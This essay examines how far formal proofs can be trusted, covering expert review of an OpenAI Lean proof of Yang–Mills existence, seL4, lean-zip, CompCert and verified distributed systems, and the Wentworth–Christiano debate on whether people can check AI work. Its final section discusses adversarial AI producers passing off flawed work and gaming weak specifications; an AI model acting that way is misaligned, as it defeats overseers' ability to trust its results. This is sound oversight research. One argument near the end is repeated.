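DoNews' *杨振宁当年的遗憾，被OpenAI补上了?* (2026) compares the phase that a quantum field has at every point of space and time to the hand of a clock. The physics should stay the same if somebody resets the clocks by different amounts in different places. That works only if there is a rule for converting between neighboring clocks, and these rules together make up a gauge field. Converting around a small closed loop may not lead back to the starting time, and the mismatch measures how strong the field is at that spot.

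In electromagnetism, each conversion turns a single clock hand, so the order of two turns doesn't matter. In 1954 Chen Ning Yang and Robert Mills replaced the clock with something that can turn in several ways, like a globe, so the order does matter. As a result, the field acts on itself. Light hardly affects other light, but gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, pull on one another. The effects are large. The quarks in a human body have very little mass of their own, as Antipov (2026) points out in *Теория Янга — Миллса простыми словами*, and most of the body's mass comes from their motion and the energy of their interaction.

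### From a grid to the continuum

In the quantum theory, every possible arrangement of the field contributes to the result, and arrangements with less mismatch count for more. On a finite grid of points, with time treated as a fourth direction of space, the average of a quantity F is

⟨F⟩ = (1/Z) ∫ F(U) · exp(−β · M(U)) dU.

Here U lists the conversion rule for every pair of neighboring points, M(U) is the total mismatch around all the small squares of the grid, β sets how heavily the mismatch counts, and Z makes the weights add up to 1. This is an ordinary integral over finitely many variables, so it is well defined.

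But space is not a grid, so to construct the theory, mathematicians have to shrink the spacing a to zero, extend the grid to all of space, and prove that the averages converge to sensible values. To keep the physics the same as a shrinks, they have to increase β roughly in proportion to the logarithm of 1/a. If β stays fixed and the field at one point stops affecting the field about five steps away, that distance is 5a, which shrinks to zero and leaves no connection between separate points.

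Nobody had managed this for a realistic theory in four dimensions when the slides *Constructive QFT and formal mathematics* appeared in 2024. The slides list papers by Tadeusz Balaban from around 1989 as the best results on Yang–Mills theory. Even two dimensions can be hard. *Construction of the 2D non-Abelian Yang-Mills-Higgs measure via stochastic quantisation* (2026) adds a second kind of field to the two-dimensional theory, and the team took ten months to develop its main ideas.

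### Why the prize problem has two parts

The mass gap is the difference in energy between empty space and the next lowest state. Light has no gap, because a light wave can have arbitrarily little energy. Yang and Mills's equations seemed to imply particles with charge but no mass, which nobody had seen. According to DoNews, Wolfgang Pauli had found similar equations earlier but left them unpublished for this reason. Although the original equations suggest no gap, physicists now believe that the quantum theory of gluons has one, because gluons bind together into heavier particles. Computer simulations on a grid support this but do not prove it for the continuum.

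In *Quantum Yang–Mills Theory*, the official description of the Millennium problem, Jaffe and Witten ask for a proof of both existence and a mass gap. Existence has to come first, since a theory needs a set of states before one of them can have the least energy. But existence doesn't guarantee a gap. The quantum theory of light without charged matter exists in the full mathematical sense and has no gap. OpenAI's Lean proof concerns existence for pure Yang–Mills theory, which has gluons but no quarks. Whether that theory has a gap was still an open question in December.

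A theorem's name can hide this kind of difference. The Lean library *lgt* has a complete proof of a theorem called `ym_mass_gap_exponential_decay`. As the library's description makes clear, the theorem is about a grid and holds only when β is below a small bound. Reaching the continuum requires β to grow without limit. The theorem even covers the grid version of electromagnetism, where the gap disappears as β grows.

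### Three sets of axioms, and what they leave out

*Constructive QFT and formal mathematics* lists three general frameworks for saying what a quantum field theory is.

| Framework | What a theory consists of | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Wightman | Operators that represent the fields and act on quantum states | Relativity holds, energy is never negative, and nothing has effects faster than light |
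| Osterwalder–Schrader | Correlations between points, with time treated as a direction of space | Regularity, symmetry, reflection positivity, and correlations that fade with distance |
| Araki–Haag–Kastler | The measurements that are possible in each region | Different regions fit together, and relativity holds |

Jaffe and Witten require axioms at least as strong as those in the first two rows. The Osterwalder–Schrader axioms are the natural ones to check after a construction on a grid, because the grid already treats time as space. Reflection positivity then ensures that the result makes sense as a quantum theory once time becomes time again. In the simplest case, the correlation depends only on the time t between two measurements, and the axiom demands that for any times t₁, t₂, … from 0 onward and any real numbers c₁, c₂, …

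Σ cᵢcⱼ S(tᵢ + tⱼ) ≥ 0,

where the sum runs over all pairs i and j. This sum becomes the squared length of a quantum state, from which physicists calculate probabilities, so it can't be negative. The function S(t) = e^(−mt) passes, because the sum is the square of Σ cᵢe^(−mtᵢ). The bell curve S(t) = e^(−t²) looks just as harmless but fails. With times 0 and 1 and numbers 1 and −3, the sum is 1 − 6e⁻¹ + 9e⁻⁴, or about −1.04.

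A theory can satisfy every axiom and still not be Yang–Mills theory. The free field describes particles of mass m that never affect one another. It satisfies all three sets of axioms, it has a mass gap of m, and physicists have understood it for decades. The first of these statements is therefore easy to prove:

```
∃T. Axioms(T) ∧ Gap(T)
∃T. Axioms(T) ∧ Gap(T) ∧ YangMills(T)
```

The second is roughly the prize problem for one choice of gauge field, if `YangMills` has the right definition. One option is to define a Yang–Mills theory as a limit of the grid theories above. But a limit of interacting grid theories can be free, meaning that it has no interactions. Michael Aizenman and Hugo Duminil-Copin proved in 2021 that this happens to another well-known theory, φ⁴, in four dimensions. Jaffe and Witten instead specify how the theory must behave. They ask for operators that correspond to the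 field strengths in Yang and Mills's equations, with correlations that match the standard textbook calculations at short distances.

In *New Member* (2025), Jonathan Washburn, who works outside academia, asked Lean's forum for feedback on a 9,250-line proof of both existence and the mass gap, described as free of axioms and `sorry`. The main theorem has the second form, with `is_pure_su3_ym` in place of `YangMills`. The proof builds on Recognition Science, Washburn's own framework. Even if the kernel accepts every line, the theorem establishes only that something meets Washburn's definition of `is_pure_su3_ym`.

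### Two weeks with the definitions

OpenAI calls its new manuscripts "raw research data" in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* and says it asked outside experts to act as "shepherds" for them. David Gross, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering that the strong force weakens at short distances, chaired the group for Yang–Mills theory. The other members were Arthur Jaffe, who wrote the problem description with Edward Witten, and the theoretical physicists Michael Douglas, Igor Klebanov and Nikita Nekrasov.

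On November 3 the group reported that it was checking whether the definitions and problem statements in the Lean proof matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and whether the Lean proof matched the written one. For the Riemann hypothesis, whose statement was already in Mathlib, volunteers finished the corresponding work in about a day. The Yang-Mills Lean files went online on November 10 (Lausson, 2026, *Après des semaines de frustration chez les mathématiciens, la preuve secrète d'OpenAI*). Until then, outsiders couldn't run a kernel on the proof, though doing so would have taken little time. The written proof has 1,147 pages (Lausson, 2026, *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète*), and the group withheld it for longer.

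On November 25, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) summed up their findings in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*. They write that a computer settles whether the formal proof is valid, and that the hard question is "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". The theorem that OpenAI offered as the test of its claim was "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory was Yang–Mills theory. The group wrote stronger tests, and OpenAI's construction passed them.

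The November 25 statement doesn't name the axioms, the missing condition or the new tests. Since the complaint was about whether the theory was Yang–Mills theory, the gap seems to have been in the part that distinguishes it from other quantum field theories, where the free field causes trouble. The mistake was harmless because the construction satisfied more than OpenAI's theorem stated. But the kernel would also have accepted the weak theorem if the construction had produced some other theory.

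Douglas and colleagues also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work the construction relies on, though they don't say whose work it was. A kernel can't check attribution, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on who had the idea.

### Rendering, concept and question

Accepting the result required judging separately that the Lean text correctly expresses the chosen axioms, that those axioms and the extra conditions capture what physicists mean by Yang–Mills theory, and that the theorem answers the question people had asked.

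A reader judges the rendering by comparing the Lean text with a textbook, which takes far less work than constructing the theory. The comparison requires knowledge of Lean and some advanced mathematics but little physics, so people who could never have found the proof can do it. Nobody has measured how often such readers would misjudge the rendering. Reviewers of much simpler textbook statements often disagreed with one another, but they did not have the kinds of tests that can expose a bad definition.

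Even an exact Lean translation can copy the wrong axioms. In 1973 Konrad Osterwalder and Robert Schrader published a proof that their axioms were equivalent to Wightman's, but one of its lemmas was false. Two years later they fixed the proof by adding a stronger condition on how fast the correlations may grow. An exact translation of the 1973 axioms would have reproduced the flaw, as happened with Erdős problem 124.

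There is no text to compare the concept with, so the judge needs to know which features of Yang–Mills theory matter and which other theories share the rest. The capability reading still holds in a limited sense. Jaffe helped to found the field that tries to construct such theories, and he and the other members could tell that the first test was too weak, although none of them had constructed this theory. But they were about as strong as human judges get, which makes them very different from a kernel that has no mathematical knowledge.

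The human effort involved is harder to assess. A few weeks of attention from five people is little compared with the decades in which mathematicians had failed to construct the theory, but it may be substantial compared with the time the AI took. OpenAI's agents found their Navier–Stokes proof in under four days, so if Yang–Mills was similar, deciding what the proof showed took longer than finding it.

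The evidence on reliability is one caught mistake, in a submission that nobody is known to have rigged. Strong physicists also make errors in work that is much better defined. *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) describes 50 unpublished calculations that physicists contributed to test AI models. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra first scored nearly 90%, then argued that several reference answers were wrong, and ended with 49 out of 50. So four or five of the experts' answers seem to have contained errors. Andreas Karch of the University of Texas at Austin, who wrote one of them, now has the model check one of his old papers each day. A wrong definition could survive expert reading in the same way, and there would be no calculation to expose it.

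The last judgment is whether the theorem answers the question, and part of it is easy. Anyone who reads the prize problem can see that it requires a mass gap and that OpenAI's existence proof doesn't establish one. Whether the existence half meets the official terms is harder to judge, because Jaffe and Witten refer to standard calculations "as described in textbooks" without saying which ones. It helped to have one of them on the committee, but few problems have that advantage.

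Even a theorem that answers the official question may not answer the one that people care about. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) dismisses OpenAI's Navier–Stokes theorem as less interesting than the version without an outside force, although it satisfies the official wording. 虎嗅网's *数学已被AI 攻陷，物理学还能撑多久？* (2026) reports that many physicists regard the Yang–Mills proof as firming up something they already took for granted. That judgment is about importance and doesn't count against the theorem. But agreement with physicists' expectations is weak evidence that the formal statement is right, since they would have expected the theory to exist whether or not the statement was right.

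### What a judge without the physics could do

A judge who knows Lean but no physics could run the kernels, compare the axioms with a textbook, and notice the missing mass gap. Such a judge could also catch a crude mistake in how the formal statement defines Yang-Mills theory, by asking an AI prover for the simplest theory that satisfies it. If the prover returned the free field, the judge would only have to know that gluons interact to see the mistake. But the judge couldn't tell a subtler substitute from Yang-Mills theory and would let it through.

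The Lean project *seiberg-witten* formalizes a famous argument about a relative of Yang–Mills theory. Physicists accept the argument, but nobody has turned it into a proof, because that would first require constructing the theory. The project states the physical assumptions as named postulates, H0 to H7, which appear in the theorems, and Lean checks that the conclusion follows from them. A physicist can judge each postulate without reading the proof, and someone who rejects H3, say, can see which theorems depend on it.

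Few people have the right knowledge. OpenAI's announcement went well beyond pure Yang–Mills theory, to the full theory of quarks and gluons and, according to DoNews, a grand unified theory. On November 25, after criticism for withholding material, Douglas and colleagues released everything they had left. They marked each item as unassessed and listed the problems they knew of. They would have preferred a short, fixed delay so that readers could get each proof with an account of what it does and doesn't establish, but they thought the physics community should set such a rule. Other researchers had meanwhile sent the group their own work on the theory. The group planned to recruit more experts but could not promise to review all of these submissions.

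## Verified software and the gap between specification and machine

The Yang–Mills group had to decide whether a formal definition captured what physicists meant. Anyone who proves a program correct faces the same question about its specification, the formal description of what the program must do. The proof is also about a mathematical model of the program, while the real program runs on chips that can fail, over networks that lose messages, and in memory that can run out.

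### What the seL4 proofs establish

The kernel of an operating system, which is unrelated to the kernel of a proof assistant, is the part with unrestricted access to the hardware, so a mistake there can damage everything else on the computer. seL4 is an unusually small kernel, with about 8,700 lines of C, that keeps programs apart and controls which of them can communicate. In July 2009 a team in Australia finished proving in Isabelle that the C code does what its specification requires. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues believed this was the first such proof for a complete general-purpose kernel (*seL4*, 2009).

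The proof links three descriptions of seL4. The abstract specification describes what each request to the kernel does, but not how. The executable specification adds the data structures and algorithms, and the C code is the program itself. The team proved that each later description refines the one before it, which means that it allows only behavior the earlier one allows. For example, a specification might let the kernel run any waiting program next, and the C code might always pick the one that has waited longest.

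To prove refinement, the team defined a relation R that holds when a state s of the lower description matches a state σ of the higher one. They then showed that every step preserves the match:

if R(s, σ) and s → s′, then there is a σ′ with σ → σ′ and R(s′, σ′).

If the two descriptions start in matching states, they still match after any number of steps. The proof covers every request a program could make, including malicious ones, so no request can crash seL4 or trap it in an endless loop as long as the proof's assumptions hold.

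Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, describe how the team later extended the proof below the C code and above the specification. Below the C code, automatic tools confirm that the compiled binary behaves as the C code should. Above the specification, the team proved security properties, including integrity, which means that a program can't change data without permission. Integrity took only 7.4 person-months because the team could prove it about the short specification, then use refinement to extend the result to the C code.

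Confidentiality, which means that a program can't learn another's secrets, was harder to prove. The original specification of seL4 was detailed enough to prove that the kernel never crashes, but it let the kernel run any waiting program. It therefore allowed a kernel whose choice depends on a secret, and other programs could observe that choice. The team spent about a year and a half of labor removing such freedom from the specification and updating the proofs.

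| | Size | Effort |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract specification | 4,900 lines of Isabelle | 4 person-months |
| Design and prototype, in the language Haskell | 5,700 lines | 2 person-years |
| C code | 8,700 lines | 2 person-months |
| Correctness proof, with tools and specifications | About 200,000 lines of Isabelle | About 20 person-years |
| Check of the binary | Mostly automatic | 2 person-years |

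Langley (2026), in *We have proof automation now*, summarizes this as proof taking about ten times as long as design and implementation, with more than 20 lines of proof for each line of C. Gernot Heiser, of the seL4 team, objects to such summaries in *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification*. About nine of the 20 person-years went into tools and libraries that other projects can reuse, and people wrote only 165,000 of the lines of proof by hand. Excluding the reusable work, the proof took about five times the effort of building the kernel, with 19 handwritten lines of proof per line of C.

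Student projects and an effort to move seL4 to another type of processor had already turned up 16 defects in the C code before the proof exposed another 144. Most were typos or misreadings of the design, but many could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole.

A theorem about prime numbers stays proved, but people keep changing software, and its proofs have to be updated to match. When the seL4 team altered how programs reply to messages, the change touched less than 5% of the code. Verifying the system again took about a person-year, or 17% of the original proof effort.

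### What seL4 leaves to people and hardware

The developers publish a list of what could still go wrong, in seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*.

| Assumption | What it leaves to people or hardware |
|---|---|
| The assembly code is right | Programmers have to review about 340 lines by hand, mostly for entering and leaving the kernel |
| The hardware works | The chip has to match its description, and nobody may tamper with it or run it too hot |
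| Caches do not affect behavior | Programmers have to manage the chip's temporary copies of data correctly |
| The boot code is right | Reviewers have to check that about 1,200 lines start the kernel in the correct state |
| The kernel's own memory accesses behave normally | The team has to have thought of every condition this requires |
| No device overwrites the kernel | System builders have to leave out devices that write directly to memory, or verify their drivers |
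| The hardware model includes every way to leak information | Somebody has to deal with leaks through timing by other means |

The proof also assumes that Isabelle's logic is consistent and that Isabelle checked this proof correctly. The developers think these two assumptions are much less likely to cause trouble than anything in the table.

For most of the verified code, Isabelle rejects a proof if a case is missing. Memory access is an exception. The team wrote down the conditions under which the kernel's view of memory is accurate, then proved that the kernel meets them, but Isabelle would not detect a condition they had forgotten. The developers say "you have to trust us that we got all necessary conditions".

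The developers know that the assumption about leaks is false, because their model of the hardware leaves out timing. On the same blog, Heiser describes GoFetch, an attack that exploits such a leak on Apple's M1 chips. These chips try to fetch data before a program asks for it. The chip treats any value that looks like a memory address as an address and fetches what is stored there. An attacker can work out an encryption program's secret key by giving the program carefully chosen text and timing memory accesses. The program's output is still correct, so a proof that it computes the right output would not prevent the attack.

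The proof used to assume that the compiler was correct, but the check of the binary removed that assumption for some types of processor. That check relies partly on two automatic provers, SONOLAR and Z3, which the developers say give less assurance than Isabelle.

seL4's developers report that in more than 15 years of testing and use, nobody has found verified code that departs from its specification. They have found small defects in every class of unverified code, including the boot code and the assumptions about hardware and compilers. The project is reporting on its own work, but it is also the source of the less flattering half of that record. The developers still run tests on verified code, to find out whether the specification describes what they wanted.

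### The two bugs in lean-zip

zlib is a widely used library for compressing data. In early 2026 Kim Morrison, who works on Lean, had Claude write a version of it in Lean and prove it correct, with little human guidance. de Moura (2026), in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, presents the main theorem. With shorter names, it reads:

```
∀data. ∀level. size(data) < 1024³ →
  decompress(compress(data, level)) = ok(data)
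```

For any data smaller than a gigabyte and any compression level, decompressing the compressed data succeeds and returns the original. The size limit comes from the way Claude built the proof. By June, Lean's developers had a version without the gigabyte limit, in which the caller sets a maximum output size and the theorem holds for any data that fits within it.

The theorem is useful, but it would also hold for a pair of programs that return their input unchanged. People have to check the library's other theorems and its tests to learn whether the output is smaller than the input, or whether other zlib programs can read it. The theorem also doesn't cover files that lean-zip did not compress, such as damaged or malicious ones.

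In April a programmer tested lean-zip by fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of random or corrupted inputs to see what breaks. According to *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, the programmer removed the theorems and documentation so that Claude, which ran the tests, would not know the code was verified. Sixteen fuzzers ran for about 19 hours and executed the program more than 105 million times. They found two bugs, and a 156-byte ZIP file could trigger either one.

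A ZIP file records the size of the data inside it. lean-zip's archive reader requested that much memory without checking the number, so a file with a recorded size of several exabytes made the program run out of memory and crash. Ordinary unzip programs compare the recorded size with the actual size of the file. Nobody had proved anything about the archive reader, so no specification required this check.

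The other bug was in the runtime that all compiled Lean programs share. To store n bytes, the runtime sets aside n + 24. A 64-bit number wraps around to zero after 2⁶⁴ − 1, like an odometer, so if the file claims the largest possible size, the sum becomes

(2⁶⁴ − 1) + 24 = 2⁶⁴ + 23 → 23.

The runtime therefore sets aside 23 bytes, and the program reads the file into that space without checking where the space ends. Mistakes of this kind can let an attacker take over a program, and this one affected every version of Lean 4 up to then.

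Neither bug contradicts the theorem, which is about two mathematical functions. The theorem doesn't cover the archive reader, and it assumes that the runtime executes the two functions correctly. Both bugs start when lean-zip's archive reader uses the stated size without checking it. A proof that the reader never requests more bytes than the file contains would have kept the program from reaching the fault in the runtime.

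The fuzzers found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code, which the programmer considers the most remarkable result. But this is better evidence for Lean as a programming language than for the proofs, since Lean's type system prevents many such errors even when no theorems have been proved about the code. The tools mainly looked for crashes and memory errors, so they might have missed cases where the program returned the wrong data without crashing.

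### Testing a verified compiler

Researchers had seen the same pattern years earlier in compilers, the programs that turn source code into machine code. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, built Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the output. If one compiler's version produced different output from the rest, that compiler was probably wrong. This comparison requires each program to have exactly one correct output, which is difficult to ensure because the C standard leaves the result of 191 kinds of operation undefined.

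Over three years, researchers testing compilers reported more than 325 bugs to 11 compiler teams. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. One of these compilers was CompCert, whose developers had proved that its main stages preserve a program's meaning.

Six of CompCert's mistranslations came from its front end, which reads the source code and had no proof. For example, it got this line wrong:

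```
return -1 <= (1 && x);
```

The expression in brackets is 0 or 1, so −1 is always smaller and the result should be 1, but CompCert gave 0. Two more bugs came from its formal model of the PowerPC processor, which omitted the requirement that a certain number fit into 16 bits. CompCert produced instructions containing −44,432, which does not fit. The next tool in the chain rejected these instructions, so no faulty program resulted.

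In about six years of processor time, Csmith found no wrong-code bugs in the verified middle stage, which optimizes the code. In GCC, a leading compiler without such a proof, 49 of the 79 reported bugs were in the corresponding stage. This is strong evidence that the proof made a difference, though Csmith left some features of C untested, including strings, recursion and floating-point arithmetic.

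### Sixteen bugs in three distributed systems

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research systems that keep copies of data on several computers. Each came with a machine-checked proof, but the study found 16 bugs through code review and testing.

Eleven of the bugs were in the shim layer, the code that connects the verified program to the network, the disk and the operating system. Chapar's proof assumed a network that delivers each message once, but its shim sent messages in a way that could lose or duplicate them. One of Verdi's bugs appeared in code generated from the verified part. A function built a list by calling itself once per entry, which is correct in mathematics, but with 500,000 entries it exhausted the memory available for such calls and crashed the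 server.

Three bugs were in the tools around the prover. When IronFleet's prover crashed, the build tool read only the first part of the error report and reported that the program had passed. IronFleet came with incompatible libraries that made the prover crash, so a developer could get a program with a false assertion through verification. Such a bug is as serious as a soundness bug in a proof assistant's kernel, but much easier to trigger by accident.

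The other two bugs were in specifications. Users of a system like IronFleet expect it to carry out each request only once, even if the network delivers it twice. IronFleet did this, but its specification did not require it. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to disable this protection, and the altered program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that their definition of correctness had never included this property. Even so, a user who relied on the proof could have lost the protection without warning.

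The bugs from all three investigations can be sorted by where the guarantee failed:

| | lean-zip | CompCert | Distributed systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| The specification was missing or too weak | 1 | 6 | 2 |
| An assumption about the surroundings was false | 1 | 2 | 11 |
| A verification tool failed | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Verified code broke its specification | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The table omits a few CompCert crashes whose causes Yang and colleagues don't describe. The division between the first two rows is partly a matter of choice, since the shim layer had no proof either.

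Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months searching specifically for mistakes in the protocols, the rules by which the computers agree, and found none, so the zeros in the last row are less likely to reflect a lack of searching. In one year of bug reports for four widely used systems without proofs, they counted 12 such mistakes. They warn against comparing the totals, because the systems without proofs are much larger and have many more users.

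### When "the output is ordered" is not enough

A function that sorts a list shows how a specification can be too weak. The obvious requirement is that the output is in increasing order, but a program that always returns the empty list meets it. Heiser shows how each repair leaves another gap:

| Requirement added | A wrong program that still passes |
|---|---|
| The output is in order | Always return the empty list |
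| It has as many numbers as the input | Return 0, 1, 2, … up to the right length |
| Every number in it occurs in the input | Turn 1, 0, 1 into 0, 0, 1 |
| Every number occurs equally often in both | None |

In Lean, the complete requirement fits into two short lines:

```
(sort a).Pairwise (· ≤ ·)
(sort a).Perm a
```

The first condition means that each number in the output is no larger than any later one. The second means that the output is a rearrangement of the input `a`. Only one output satisfies both conditions for a given list of numbers, but the specification still permits a program that takes a thousand years or, like Verdi's function, needs more memory than the computer has.

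De Moura argues that proof is safer than testing because a program can be built to pass a fixed set of tests, while "a proof cannot be gamed". That is true only if the specification is complete. If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a hostile programmer can write one that always returns an empty list and supply a valid proof that it meets the specification. Fonseca and colleagues similarly obtained approval for a weakened IronFleet. A weak specification can even be worse than a test suite, since almost any test would expose this sorting program.

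Fonseca and colleagues propose finding such gaps by deliberately damaging the program and checking whether it still passes verification. If it does, the damaged feature is missing from the specification. Their tool makes random changes to functions that a developer selects. In three of IronFleet's functions, it disabled the protection against duplicates while still passing verification, after an average of 18 attempts in one function, 377 in another and 8,015 in the third.

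### Does a specification cost as much as the program?

A common objection to verified software is that writing a full specification takes as much work as writing the program. If that were true, someone who wanted a program from an untrusted producer would save no work by writing only the specification.

seL4 seems to be a clear counterexample. Its abstract specification took four person-months, while the design and code took 26. Written in the same notation, the specification is a third as long as the C code. However, the team was designing the kernel in Haskell at the same time, so some of the thinking behind the specification is probably in the other total. The first stage of the proof also led to about 300 changes in the specification.

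The ratio of specification to code varies widely across the six verified systems for which Heiser gives figures. CertiKOS, another operating-system kernel, has 1,400 lines of specification for 6,500 lines of code. At the other extreme, a small system that Heiser does not name has 600 lines of specification for 500 lines of code.

De Moura says that a specification is easier to write than an optimized program, and suggests using a slow but obviously correct program as the specification. For sorting, this could be a program that repeatedly takes the smallest remaining number. An AI system then writes a fast version and proves that the two always give the same result. This method works well when the program is complicated because it has to be fast. The slow program can still contain a misunderstanding, and the proof would guarantee that the fast one shares it. Klein and colleagues concede that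 seL4 has the same limitation, but argue that mistakes are easier to notice in a shorter and simpler description.

The objection is stronger when the task is complicated. A full specification of a program that calculates welfare payments under hundreds of special rules has to include every rule, which makes it nearly the program itself. Compilers are in between. Yang and colleagues point out that a compiler's specification has to describe both the programming language and the processor, and that such descriptions are "complex and error-prone". But other projects can reuse a good description of C, whereas the welfare rules serve only one program.

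So the objection is wrong for sorting, compression and operating-system kernels, where a short description can cover a lot of clever code. It is nearly right for programs that mostly consist of rules. Even a relatively short specification takes effort to judge. An outsider who wants to know what the C code of seL4 does must read 4,900 lines of specification, almost as many as define the list of finite simple groups. The security theorems help, because they state more directly what most users want from a kernel.

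Until recently, writing the proof took far more work than writing the specification. Heiser cites a finding that the size of a handwritten proof grows with the square of the size of the statement, so a specification twice as long needs about four times as much proof. This gave engineers a reason to leave requirements out. AI is weakening that reason. *Lean for AI, AI for Lean* (de Moura, 2026) reports that ten AI agents built a small programming language in a weekend and proved 52 theorems about it, without de Moura writing any code. As proofs become easier to produce, deciding what to prove becomes a larger share of the human work.

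*Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026) describes an AI system that studies existing software, decides what the software should do, and writes both the specifications and the proofs with almost no human involvement. It produced more than 1,200 theorems across three codebases and found real bugs in a drone's autopilot. The bugs are good evidence that some of its specifications were useful. The number of theorems is much weaker evidence, since a theorem showing only that a sorting program's output is in order would count as one of them.

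## Whether the property carries over to overseeing AI

Even if an AI system can prove a thousand theorems about a program, someone still has to decide which of them matter. Plans for supervising very capable AI depend on people making such judgments about work they could not have done themselves. Wentworth and Christiano disagree about how often people can do this, and formal proof supports each of them on a different point.

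### Programs that halt

In 2022 Wentworth argued that people believe checking is easier than doing because they draw on a biased sample of problems. Computer scientists get this belief from thinking about NP, roughly the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Most of them believe that some of these problems are much harder to solve than to check, a conjecture known as P ≠ NP. But NP includes only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so the conjecture supports only the claim that checking is easier than doing when checking is easy, which Wentworth finds much less impressive.

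Wentworth's counterexample is the task of writing a program that halts. This is trivial, since the program can just print "hello" and stop. But checking whether any given program halts is the halting problem, which no program can solve in general.

Christiano replied that most people's confidence comes from everyday life. Reviewing a paper takes less work than writing it, and investigators often catch a fraud with much less effort than went into it. A judge can also refuse borderline work. Suppose someone asks for a pile of sand more than six inches tall. Judging a pile of 6.0000001 inches takes precise instruments and a careful definition of "tall", but the judge can ask for a taller pile. Similarly, a judge who wanted a program that halts and received one that searches for a contradiction in the axioms of arithmetic can ask for a different program.

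Wentworth answered that the difficulty comes from adversaries. A hostile producer looks for work that seems clearly good but isn't, so the judge has no reason to send it back. He argued that reviewing papers is easy only because reviewers don't have to catch every error. If missing one carried the death penalty, hardly anyone would feel competent to review. Christiano responded that nobody would then be competent to write papers either, and that a meaningful chance of catching bad work is enough for delegating to AI. That chance seems to be enough for work that people can correct later, but not where a single failure would be catastrophic.

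Christiano also suggested having another AI system help the judge by pointing out flaws. Finding security holes in a large program is hard because the defender has to search everywhere, while an attacker needs only one hole. But confirming a hole is usually easy once somebody points it out. Christiano asked for an example of a vulnerability that people could not confirm even after someone had explained it.

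Wentworth thought that people would usually miss such examples, so not having seen any is weak evidence that they are rare. Christiano countered that difficulty comes in degrees. Researchers can look for flaws that take one hour, ten hours or a hundred hours to confirm, and someone who claims to have found a security hole can prove it by breaking in. In the entries he had looked at from a contest for deceptive C programs, laypeople could quickly recognize the tricks once someone pointed them out.

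The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture fits Christiano's account, because Gopinathan reduced it within days to something anyone could check. Wentworth could fairly reply that this is only an example of a flaw that people found.

### Asking for a proof as well

"Does this program halt?" and "Is this a proof that it halts?" are very different questions. Take this program:

```
n = 10
while n > 0:
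    n = n - 1
```

The program halts because n starts at 10, falls by 1 in each round, and ends the loop when it reaches 0. This proof is routine to check, and so is a formal proof that a far more complicated program halts. Wentworth's example is hard because its program comes with no explanation. A judge who requires a proof along with the program has an easy job, and a producer who is free to choose the program can choose one with a simple proof.

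Another example from the same discussion is the product of two primes. Producing one takes a single multiplication, but recognizing one can be very hard when the number is long. The judge has to search for factors when given only 8,051, but if 83 and 97 are also provided, the judge only has to check that these two small numbers are prime and multiply them.

Demanding a proof helps less when nobody designed the object to be checkable. A company that wants to know whether its old payroll system is secure, or whether a trained neural network is safe, can't substitute one that is easier to check, because it cares about that particular system.

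Claims also differ in the evidence that can support them. An input that breaks a program is obvious evidence that such an input exists, but there is no equally obvious evidence that no input breaks it. Christiano's helper is good at pointing out specific flaws, but if it finds none, the judge learns only that this helper failed to find one. As a commenter objected, repeatedly finding and fixing flaws never gives a reason to believe that none remain.

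A formal proof can supply that reason, since it is a finite text that covers every case. In the program above, the same argument works if n starts at any natural number, so a few lines cover infinitely many programs, which no amount of testing can do.

### What the theory guarantees

A program can check any proof in a formal system, such as the logic of Lean, but somebody has to supply the proof first.

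Some true statements have no proof in the system. For example, the program that searches for a contradiction in the usual axioms of arithmetic runs forever if those axioms are consistent. But Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that consistent axioms can't prove that the program runs forever, because that would prove their own consistency. Set theory can prove it, but unless set theory is inconsistent, it can't prove that the same kind of search through its own axioms runs forever. A stronger system always settles some of these questions and raises new ones.

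Even when a proof exists, nobody can say in advance how long it might be. Suppose there were a computable function f such that every provable statement s had a proof of length at most f(|s|), where |s| is the length of s. Then a program could determine whether any statement is provable:

1. Compute f(|s|).
2. List every text up to that length.
3. Check whether any of them is a proof of s.

Suppose a computable function f took the length of any provable statement s and gave an upper limit on the length of its shortest proof. A program could then decide whether s is provable by checking every candidate proof up to that limit. If none were valid, s would have no proof. But no program can decide provability, so no such f exists. For any computable function, however fast it grows, some provable statement has a shortest proof longer than the limit it gives. Some short, provable statements therefore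 have no proof that would fit in any computer.

We can't infer much from these worst cases about the statements people care about. Even the length of a known proof is a poor estimate of the length of the shortest one, as the compact rewrite of the Riemann proof showed.

A judge who insists on proofs moves the difficulty to the producer, who has to find the proof as well as the answer. For seL4, the proof took far more work than the program. AI has sharply reduced the effort of finding proofs, but the producer still has to throw away good work that it can't prove to be good.

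Accepting only answers with a proof the judge can check within the time limit is safe, provided that the specification is right, but it rules out every good answer without such a proof. This matters little if some answer with a checkable proof is nearly as useful as the best good answer. Sorting a list meets that condition, because programmers know how to prove fast sorting programs correct. For advice about a divorce, there may well be no answers with a checkable proof, since nobody knows how to write the specification. Wentworth and Christiano disagree mainly about how often a good enough answer has a checkable proof, and none of the theorems above settles that. Competition also matters, because a rival that doesn't have to prove anything can use any good answer.

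### Letting people check only the question

*Asking the Right Question* (Miranda, 2026) proposes that a proof assistant check the answer and a person check the question. The idea came from a conversation in Miranda's lab, where colleagues worried that models write faster than anyone can read and that students were becoming confident of results they couldn't explain. Miranda replies, as Pollack did, that people can skip the proof and read only the statement and what it depends on.

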